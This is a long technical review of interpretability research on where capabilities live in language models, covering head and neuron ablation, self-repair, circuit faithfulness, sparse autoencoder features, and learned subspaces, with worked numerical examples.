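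Filtering out such heads is sensible and resembles Christ and colleagues' subtraction. But the detailed results compare each of the four abilities only with the general tests, not with the other abilities. Removing the mathematics heads might also damage programming, so the results don't show a double dissociation between the two.

Bair and colleagues also say that larger models localise capabilities more strongly. The losses in points give some support for this in the Llama models, but the larger models had more to lose. As a share of the original GSM8K score, the loss was 69 per cent in the 1B model, 62 per cent in the 3B model and 52 per cent in the 8B model. The Qwen models show no steady trend in mathematics either. (Five heads are a smaller part of a larger model, which makes these comparisons harder to interpret.)

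Bair and colleagues looked for attention heads that support hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced scores on all three subjects, and on the test of academic subjects, to about the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Removing the same head hardly affected scores on another set of multiple-choice science questions, so it probably helps the model handle a question format rather than supply knowledge. They found no such head in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, where removing the five heads selected for each hazardous subject lowered scores by at most 3.2 points.

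Bair and colleagues say the heads are necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, they kept the heads for a task, switched off most of the others, and got poor performance. The rest of the computation must happen elsewhere, and much of it may be in MLP neurons.

### Have neurons had the same test?

In this study, Bair and colleagues removed only attention heads, so their results can't show that heads are a better unit than neurons for locating capabilities.

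Comparing five heads with five neurons would also be unfair. Each head in Llama 3.1 8B produces 128 numbers before they are mixed back into the residual stream, so removing five heads removes 640 numbers at every token, compared with five numbers for five neurons. A fairer experiment would group neurons into sets about as large as a head's output, then apply the same regression and tests to those sets.

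The regression could also search for individual neurons, but the number of runs needed would depend on how many neurons matter. In theory, the number of runs should grow roughly as $k \log(N/k)$, where $N$ is the number of units and $k$ is the number that matter. Finding five important neurons among 352,000 would take only about twice as many runs as finding five important heads among 1,024. If 500 neurons mattered, finding them would take more than 100 times as many runs as finding the five heads.

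Other work suggests that arithmetic needs both attention heads and neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) finds a circuit for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B that contains attention heads and MLPs. The circuit still reproduced most of the model's behaviour when only 1 per cent of the neurons in the first MLP layer were kept, and the same was true of the middle and late layers. A reasonable interpretation is that a few heads move the numbers and small sets of neurons then compute with them, in which case removing either should make the answer wrong.

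### Heads whose removal helps

If removing one head can hurt a model's performance on a task, removing another might improve it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in three models with about 3 billion parameters each. They removed each head in turn, selected the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing every combination of one to three of those ten, 175 in all. They then tested the best combination on questions they had not used in the search.

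Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was SmolLM3's on arithmetic, from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent. Llama 3.2 3B gained 6.3 points on arithmetic and 5.2 on programming. Some gains are small enough to be chance (SmolLM3's 1.6 points on programming amount to eight questions out of 500), but chance alone is unlikely to produce 12 improvements out of 12.

It seems strange that training would leave a model with parts that make it worse. Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation, using a very small attention model that learns two tasks. The inputs $U$, $V$ and $W$ are each randomly $+1$ or $-1$:

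- In task A, the model sees $U$ and $V$, and the right answer is $bV$. It should ignore $U$.
- In task B, the model sees $U$ and $W$, and the right answer is $aU + cW$. It needs $U$.

The model's prediction is $w_0U + w_1V + w_2W$, and it has to use the same $w_0$ for both tasks. Its average squared errors are

$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1 - b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0 - a)^2 + (w_2 - c)^2 .$$

The total error is smallest at the compromise $w_0 = a/2$, with $w_1 = b$ and $w_2 = c$. If $a = 2$, then $w_0 = 1$ and the model has an error of 1 on each task.

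The model has three heads, and many ways of dividing the inputs among them would give the same predictions. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small random starting values puts each input almost entirely in one head, chosen at random. The probability that the head handling $U$ handles neither of the other inputs is $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{9}$. In that case, removing the head changes $w_0$ to about 0, which lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4.

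The head makes the same contribution of $U$ in both tasks, but a researcher who tested only task A would conclude that it interferes with the model's abilities, while one who tested only task B would call it necessary. The effect of a lesion therefore depends on what the task requires as well as on what the head does. A head that helps with half the problems in a benchmark and hinders the other half could look unimportant.

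Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this explains the gains in real models. Removing a head might instead, for example, correct a flaw in how the model writes its answers. The theory also makes a prediction about what the improved models lose on other tasks, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report those losses. Still, conflicts of this kind could explain some odd results with neurons, such as the 36-point improvement on film reviews when Huang and colleagues erased Llama2-13B's mathematics neurons.

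### Self-repair

The two interchangeable heads in the toy example resemble the hydra effect mentioned earlier, in which other components compensate for a missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred word. The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

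On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should usually be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. On one prompt, for instance, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs that had been lowering the score of the preferred word also lowered it less.

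Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of "Ottawa". When researchers ablate the head, a later head's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and a late MLP lowers the score by 0.5 instead of 1. The score falls by $3 - 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$, so the ablation measures only half of the head's direct contribution. Researchers call this compensation by later components self-repair.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. It occurred for many heads in the later layers of their models, but it was incomplete and varied from one prompt to another.

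The name suggests that the model detects damage and responds to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing new switches on. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then changed those neurons' signal by degrees and measured the contribution of later units. Within the normal range of the signal, the contribution followed a straight line:

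$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. A unit with $\mathrm{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$ contributes −2 in the intact model, where it acts as a counterweight, and +1 when the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases, although the change makes it look like a backup that has switched on.

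Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The units were chosen for their links to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may be different elsewhere. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate signal strengths not used to fit them.

Counterweights may not account for all self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes, one by one, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text. As more are removed, other heads stop suppressing the copied word, which fits the counterweight account. But the response from a separate group of backup heads also grows. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads doesn't reproduce that response, so it seems to depend on indirect connections.

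A small loss after ablation is poor evidence that a head is unimportant. Induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, are among the best-understood heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removes the five strongest induction heads in each of several models and measures how much less the model benefits from seeing a random passage twice. The models lose between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the benefit, so these five heads are not the whole mechanism in any of the models tested.

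### Circuits for language and arithmetic

Circuit studies look for everything that a behaviour needs, including the connections between heads and MLPs. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used this approach to test whether models separate the form of language from its use. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as tracking which object is in which box.

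To test a circuit, they run the model on a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet", but give every connection outside the circuit the activations from "The key on the cabinet". A good circuit should still lead the model to prefer "are" to "is". Its faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{altered}}},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer. If the preference is 0.8 in the full model, −0.7 on the altered prompt and 0.6 with the circuit, the faithfulness is $1.3/1.5 = 0.87$. This is a test of sufficiency, which most neuron studies lack. Hanna and colleagues kept adding connections until each circuit reached 0.85, which took between 0.7 and 3 per cent of the connections for the average task.

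Overlap and cross-task faithfulness measure different kinds of similarity between circuits. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Cross-task faithfulness is how well the circuit for one task performs another. If two circuits of 100 connections each share only ten, their overlap is 10/190, or 0.05, but each may still perform the other's task if those ten account for most of the performance on both tasks. If they share 90, their overlap is 0.82, but one may fail at the other's task because it lacks a single essential connection.

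The two measures gave different results:

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the direction |

The formal tasks hardly form a group when judged by overlap, although all these figures are well above chance. (Two random circuits with 2 per cent of the connections each would have an overlap of about 0.01.) Cross-task faithfulness does show a division, which became clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole heads and MLPs instead of connections. But at a score of 0.11, a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, far less than it would if a single set of components handled grammar.

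Every MLP was in every circuit, and most of the connections shared by all the tasks were between MLPs. So a search restricted to attention heads leaves out components that all these tasks need.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, controlled the format more tightly by giving models the same sums in digits and in words, and by also asking them to spell out a sum without calculating it. The table gives the faithfulness of some circuits in Qwen3-8B, each containing 2.5 per cent of the model's connections.

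| Circuit found for | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out a sum | Verb agreement | Pronoun gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Spelling out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

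The circuit for sums written in digits and the circuit for sums written in words each work almost equally well on either format, so they don't depend much on how the sum is written. Both are useless for verb agreement. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the circuits for language and arithmetic are largely separate.

The separation is weaker in the other direction. The circuit for verb agreement scores 0.24 on sums written in digits, which is 40 per cent of the arithmetic circuit's score. The circuit for spelling out a sum reaches 80 per cent, although spelling out requires no calculation. Kisako and colleagues suggest that fixing the size of the circuits adds unnecessary connections to those for easy tasks. When they let the size vary, the spelling circuits transferred less well, but the broad division remained.

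Kisako and colleagues also tested whether language and arithmetic share a way of handling nested structure. One task was to find the part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first, and the other was to find the main word of a sentence's innermost phrase. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for each task scored less than 0.2 on the other task, compared with 0.57 and 0.69 on their own. They caution that low overlap doesn't establish independence, because a few shared connections can matter a great deal.

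High faithfulness doesn't establish that a circuit is one mechanism, either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits using datasets that mix two tasks. For one mixture, the circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.63 on both tasks, although the circuit found for one of them alone had a negative score on the other. This doesn't happen with every mixture, but the faithfulness score doesn't show when it does. A circuit for a broad mathematics benchmark could likewise be several circuits for different kinds of problem.

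Self-repair can also make circuits incomplete, because a backup head that does little in the intact model is easy to leave out. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such backups by removing the main heads and measuring how much more damage removing each remaining head then did than it had in the intact model. On a well-known task in which the model has to work out which of two people received something, adding the heads they found to the existing circuit roughly halved its incompleteness score, from 0.47 to 0.24.

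## Are learned features better units than neurons?

Neurons, attention heads and layers are units of the architecture, and a trained network may organise its information differently. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that have little in common. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into simpler parts, describes three such neurons from one layer of Gemma 3 270M. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Barez and colleagues report that interpretability research has shifted towards learned features, which are usually directions in activation space, and polysemantic neurons are a large part of the reason.

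### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, as in gated MLPs. It has to represent three features of a text: being in French, mentioning chess and containing a recipe. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$ for French, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for chess and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for recipes.

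Later layers can read a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the results and treating a negative total as zero.

| Features in the text | Activations | French reading | Chess reading | Recipe reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
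| French and chess | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer represents any feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When two features occur together, each reading is half as strong, and when all three do, they cancel out. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a huge number of directions almost at right angles to each other, so features can interfere much less than in this example.

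Neither neuron in this layer represents chess by itself. If researchers set neuron 2 to zero while the model reads about chess, the activations become $(-0.5, 0)$, and the readings for chess and recipes are both 0.25. The later layers can no longer tell the two apart, though they can still recognise French.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, however, as the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If the layer had only two features, with directions $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, both neurons would respond to both features. But there would be no superposition, because the layer would have as many neurons as features, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate the features exactly.

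In either case, something can have a precise location even if it is spread across many neurons. Chess uses every neuron in the toy layer but lies along a single direction. If a real feature were spread evenly over 5,000 neurons, zeroing ten of them would remove 0.2 per cent of its signal, whereas subtracting its direction would remove all of it. So although Huang and colleagues find no stable set of neurons for a fact, the fact may still have a stable location in some other unit.

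### Training a sparse autoencoder

Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so researchers try to learn the directions from its activations. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each vector of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use this form:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

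The vector $w_i$ detects feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, and $d_i$ is its direction. There are $F$ features, usually many more than there are numbers in $x$, and $b$ and $c_i$ are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the second penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by making activations tiny and directions very long to compensate.

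Suppose that $\lambda = 0.1$ in the toy layer and the text is about chess. A dictionary that contains the chess direction can reconstruct the activations exactly with one feature of strength 1, which gives a penalty of 0.1. A dictionary that contains only the neurons' own axes needs two features, with strengths 0.5 and 0.87, which gives a penalty of 0.137. Training therefore favours the chess direction if chess appears often enough in the data.

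This loss doesn't measure what the model does with its activations, so a dictionary can reconstruct them well using directions that later layers never distinguish.

### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

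A random subset of the features in the smallest dictionary was compared with every neuron in the earlier layers, to test whether the features simply duplicated individual neurons. For 82 per cent of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

They then compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of each unit from examples of text that activated it, then used the explanation to predict the unit's activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for features. The researchers also inspected 50 of each themselves and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

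Changing some features also changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. One feature was active on the names of computer functions that add numbers, including one that only called another function to do the addition. The researchers showed the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and forced this feature to five times its normal maximum. The model then answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

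This is better defined than "mathematics" or "coding", and one number in the dictionary controls it. However, the feature seems to indicate which operation the function performs. The rest of the model still has to compute that 1 plus 2 is 3, so the experiment doesn't locate the ability to add.

### Features and neurons for the same facts

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared features and neurons on factual questions, a year after proposing query localization. They used Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, existing autoencoders for every layer, and the same ParaRel facts as Dai and colleagues.

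For each fact, they selected the most active features, set them to zero, rebuilt the activations from the remaining features and put the result back into the model. For neurons, they set the activations to zero directly. The table gives the share of the correct answer's probability that the model lost and an interpretability score, the correlation between a unit's real activations and those GPT-4o mini predicted.

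| Unit | Probability lost, 2B | Probability lost, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Features of the MLP | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Features of the residual stream after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The top row exaggerates the advantage of features, because removing a direction from the residual stream is a blunter intervention than zeroing a neuron. The MLP features are a fairer comparison, and they still had a much larger effect than the neurons. Some of that effect could come from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the activations.

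In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues removed units one at a time in order of activation. Removing a single feature from the residual stream reduced the answer's probability by about 60 per cent, roughly three times as much as removing a single neuron. But ranking by activation puts neurons at a disadvantage. When Dai and colleagues chose neurons by activation, zeroing them barely affected the answer.

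Chen and colleagues also tested how selective the units are. They took the features and neurons linked to facts from five relations, then gave the model sets of 2,591 facts, varying the share from those relations from 0 to 100 per cent. The features' average activation rose steadily with this share. The neurons were active even when none of the facts were relevant, and their average activation hardly changed as the share rose from 60 to 100 per cent. The features were therefore more selective for these relations, though the test can't show that any of them is specific to a single fact.

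For the erasure test, the researchers trained the models on 1,500 invented private details, such as social security numbers, each with six wordings of the question. To erase a detail, the neuron method set all the output weights of the selected neurons to zero. The feature method, FeatureErase, used each feature's direction to find the positions in the MLP where the feature was strongest, and set only the corresponding weights to zero. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

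| Measure | FeatureErase | Neuron method |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails to give the private detail | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| It also fails when the question has new wording | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| It still answers unrelated questions correctly | 0.60 | 0.19 |

The larger model showed the same pattern, and in both models FeatureErase changed perplexity about a third as much as the neuron method did. The result for new wordings is impressive, because neurons found with one wording often fail to carry over to another. However, FeatureErase can zero individual weights, while the neuron method zeroes a neuron's whole output, so the comparison changes both the unit and the precision of the edit. Zeroing individual weights chosen by neuron attribution would separate the two effects. FeatureErase also still depends on neurons, because its last step translates features back into the model's own weights.

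### A few hundred neurons for verb agreement

The case against neurons also depends on how researchers measure and select them. Earlier circuit studies comparing neurons with SAE features often measured the "neurons" in the MLP's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured them one step earlier, straight after the nonlinearity.

The difference matters because the second matrix mixes the neurons. If only neuron $i$ is active, the activations contain one nonzero number, $a_i$. The output is $a_i v_i$, and $v_i$ usually has a nonzero value in every one of the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream. In the output, a computation that uses one neuron therefore looks as if it uses thousands of units. The output also lacks the preferred axes that the nonlinearity gives the hidden layer.

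Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb should be "does", not "do", even though "managers" is closer. They used 300 pairs of sentences from each of four templates to find the circuits, and 40 other pairs to test them. They built each circuit from the units with the highest attribution scores and replaced the activations of the rest with averages.

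They measured faithfulness much as Hanna and colleagues did. They also measured completeness, which is how much of the behaviour remains after they remove the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The two measures test whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, a different attribution method, circuits of MLP activations and circuits of SAE features were about the same size.

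Integrated gradients are slow and can be noisy in deep networks. RelP needs only one backward pass. For each input, it treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants, which makes most of the network linear. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is then a product of two linear terms. If these are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but multiplying each term by its gradient and adding the results gives $2 \times 3 + 3 \times 2 = 12$. RelP halves each product, so the scores add up to the correct total of 6.

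With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and about 100 are enough to control the behaviour, according to the paper's summary. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 neurons. The count of 200 treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. The researchers used RelP only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the unmodified model, so RelP's simplifications can't create a false success.

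The comparison also favored the features, because the circuits could include the autoencoder's reconstruction error as an extra unit. Arora and colleagues report similar results in two Gemma 2 models. But these results don't show that facts or broad capabilities are equally sparse. Verb agreement is a common and simple operation, and Niu and colleagues had already found neurons that respond to grammatical number.

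A second experiment, which comes closer to facts, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to name the capital of the state containing a given city, such as Austin for Dallas. RelP found 257 important neurons for this question. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. For example, when the "Texas" group was suppressed, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

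The groups are easier to interpret than the neurons in them. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The researchers chose the groups by hand and tried a range of strengths for each. These neurons support steps in recalling the answer, but none appears to be reserved for the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

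### When a feature is a neuron

Some learned features are near copies of single neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders, which are dictionaries that learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. They called a feature a neuron feature if the direction that activates it and the direction it writes both closely match those of a single neuron.

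Neuron features were a minority of each dictionary but were active more than ten times as often as the other features. There were very few in the early layers, but in the late layers they accounted for over half of all feature activity. In one arithmetic test, removing the contributions of features that matched known addition neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

This seems to contradict Templeton and colleagues, who found that most features match no neuron. But they took their features from the middle of the residual stream, where the outputs of many layers mix, and they sampled features at random, so common features counted no more than rare ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied individual MLPs and found the closest matches in the later layers.

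They also tested whether training a dictionary twice from different random starting values produces the same features. The table shows the results for one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Features in the dictionary | Features that recur in the second run | Recurring features that match a neuron | Share of activity from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
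| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

A dictionary about 30 times larger had only slightly more than twice as many recurring features. In the largest dictionary, more than 86 per cent of the activity came from features that the second run didn't reproduce. If a researcher finds a fact in one of those features, another researcher using the same model and data may not find that feature.

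Neurons don't have this problem, because they are part of the model. In one test, Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLPs with versions that kept only the most active neurons and added a simple trained correction to the output. These versions reproduced the model's predictions more accurately than transcoders did, even though they reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to make little difference to what the model does, which their reconstruction loss would allow.

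Features were still clearly better at fine distinctions. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases for features and in almost none for neurons. In another example, the model used three polysemantic neurons for the colour red, and the transcoder combined small groups of neurons into a feature that responded only to red.

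### Polysemantic neurons reconsidered

How polysemantic a neuron looks depends on which activations researchers examine. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, neurons were about as easy to interpret as features when only the strongest activations counted, but harder to interpret when the whole range counted. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds that different concepts tend to activate the same neuron at different strengths, with little overlap, which may explain the difference. The right unit might then be a neuron within a certain range of activation, and zeroing the whole neuron would be too coarse a test because it removes every concept at once.

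*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other papers from the company Goodfire. Cammarata (2026) proposes that much apparent polysemanticity arises because a neuron generalises repeatedly across related patterns, so its responses only look unrelated. Tigges and colleagues (2026) report that computation is sparse in the neurons of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they activate strongly.

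A study of many models suggests that both sides may be describing real neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked across independently trained models for pairs of neurons that respond similarly to the same text. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of these shared neurons grew as a power of the total, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many shared ones, so their proportion would fall by 60 per cent.

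The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the others remained less selective. Larger models may therefore contain more neurons with a clear meaning, even though these make up a smaller share of the total. A random sample of neurons will mostly contain ones without a clear meaning, but attribution on a common task may well pick out ones that have one.

### Dictionary size, sparsity and redundancy

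An autoencoder has no correct number of features. A dictionary that is too small leaves out concepts or combines them, and one that is too large has features that are never active or duplicate others. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, about 2 per cent of features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens when the dictionary had 1 million features, 35 per cent when it had 4 million and 65 per cent when it had 34 million.

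Chen and colleagues suggest that dictionary size hardly matters, because maps of active features looked alike at four sizes. But the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so similar maps are weak evidence that the dictionaries contain the same features.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that a few features often dominate. In autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input, and over 30 per cent in some autoencoders. The dominant features were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest.

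Researchers usually average interpretability over features, which hides how much of a dictionary's activity comes from features that are hard to interpret. If 9,990 of a dictionary's 10,000 features are clear and the other ten are muddled, the average feature looks almost perfect, even if those ten supply 30 per cent of the activity.

Forcing an autoencoder to use fewer features per input may make this worse. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found that dominance increased with sparsity in 17 of 18 combinations of autoencoder design and dictionary size. The extra sparsity may come from suppressing minor features rather than from separating concepts more finely.

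A random baseline can show whether training the dictionary added anything. When Chen and colleagues removed random directions, the answer's probability fell by only 3 to 5 per cent. Not just any direction would do, then, but random directions are a weak baseline. In one kind of transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features not matching a neuron stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, where 1 means no change. In another kind, most of the active ones moved far from their starting directions. A stricter control would train the same autoencoder on a model with random weights. If its features received similar interpretability scores, the scores would mostly reflect patterns in the text.

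### Learned subspaces

Neurons and SAE features are fixed before researchers choose a variable to look for. Distributed alignment search instead learns a subspace, meaning one or more directions, for a particular variable. Suppose the variable is the first number in a sum. Researchers run the model on "2 + 5" and "4 + 5", then replace the part of the first run's activations that lies in the subspace with the same part from the second run. They adjust the subspace until this replacement makes the model answer the first sum with 9.

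Shilov and colleagues describe how Feucht and colleagues used this method to find where Llama 3.1 8B does addition, then selected the 28 neurons in layer 18 whose output weights lined up best with the learned subspaces. Using a simple attribution score, Shilov and colleagues found 17 of these 28 among the top 40 neurons for sums, and 14 of 15 for questions about weekdays. In this case, the learned subspaces and the attribution score largely identify the same neurons.

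Other information may not be confined to a small set of neurons. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) approximated a model's representation of a sentence with a formula that combines a vector for each word with a vector for its role. They could then edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This structure is spread across the whole representation vector, but it can still be edited very precisely.

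The search for a learned subspace can create the effect it is meant to find. Makelov and colleagues describe an illusion of this kind, which can be illustrated with two coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 on one prompt and −1 on another, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but changing it would affect later layers. The activations are then $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and neither coordinate causes the difference in the model's answers.

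Suppose a researcher now swaps the component along the diagonal direction $(0.71, 0.71)$, which changes the first prompt's activations to $(0, -1)$. The swap has taken information from the first coordinate, which has no effect on the answer, and written it to the second, which was inactive. This may change the answer, so the diagonal appears to carry the variable. Wang and Veitch's experiment raised the same concern about trained interventions, which often worked at attention heads that had looked irrelevant. Researchers can test for the illusion by splitting the subspace into the part that later layers read and the part they don't, and checking whether the first part differs between the prompts before any swap.

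### Models trained to have cleaner units

Researchers can also train a model to have better units, rather than look for them in a finished model. Arora and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues on weight-sparse transformers, which are trained so that most of their weights are zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a researcher can follow a computation from one unit to the next without first learning a dictionary of features. Arora and colleagues suggest that ordinary models may be moving in a similar direction, because gated MLPs may represent more features without losing sparsity, and mixture-of-experts models use only some of their MLPs on each token.

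A circuit with few connections is easier to read, but it may not be faithful to the model. Suppose a model decides how to close a quotation by combining two cues, the opening mark and the surrounding punctuation. If the cues always agree in the test data, researchers can remove everything that handles the second cue and still get perfect scores, even though the remaining circuit follows a simpler rule than the full model. To detect this, they would need to compare the circuit's choices with the full model's on examples where the cues conflict. Even if the choices match, the result applies to a model trained to be sparse, and an ordinary model may handle quotations differently.

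## Does a model divide its work the way we name tasks?

Before looking inside a model, researchers usually choose something people already have a name for, such as mathematics or sentiment. They then collect examples of it and rank neurons by how much they matter for those examples. Some neurons will always rank highest, so this method produces a list whether or not anything in the model corresponds to the name. Two tasks with different names could use the same neurons, and one task could use several unrelated sets.

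### Adding six months to August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same mechanism to answer "What month is six months after August?" and "6 + 8 =", although the first looks like a question about the calendar and the second like arithmetic. August is the eighth month, so the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

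When the researchers copied the part of the activations that carries the answer from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from questions about months into sums, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. The copying never made it answer a sum with a month. At this stage the model still distinguishes 9 from 21, although both lead to September.

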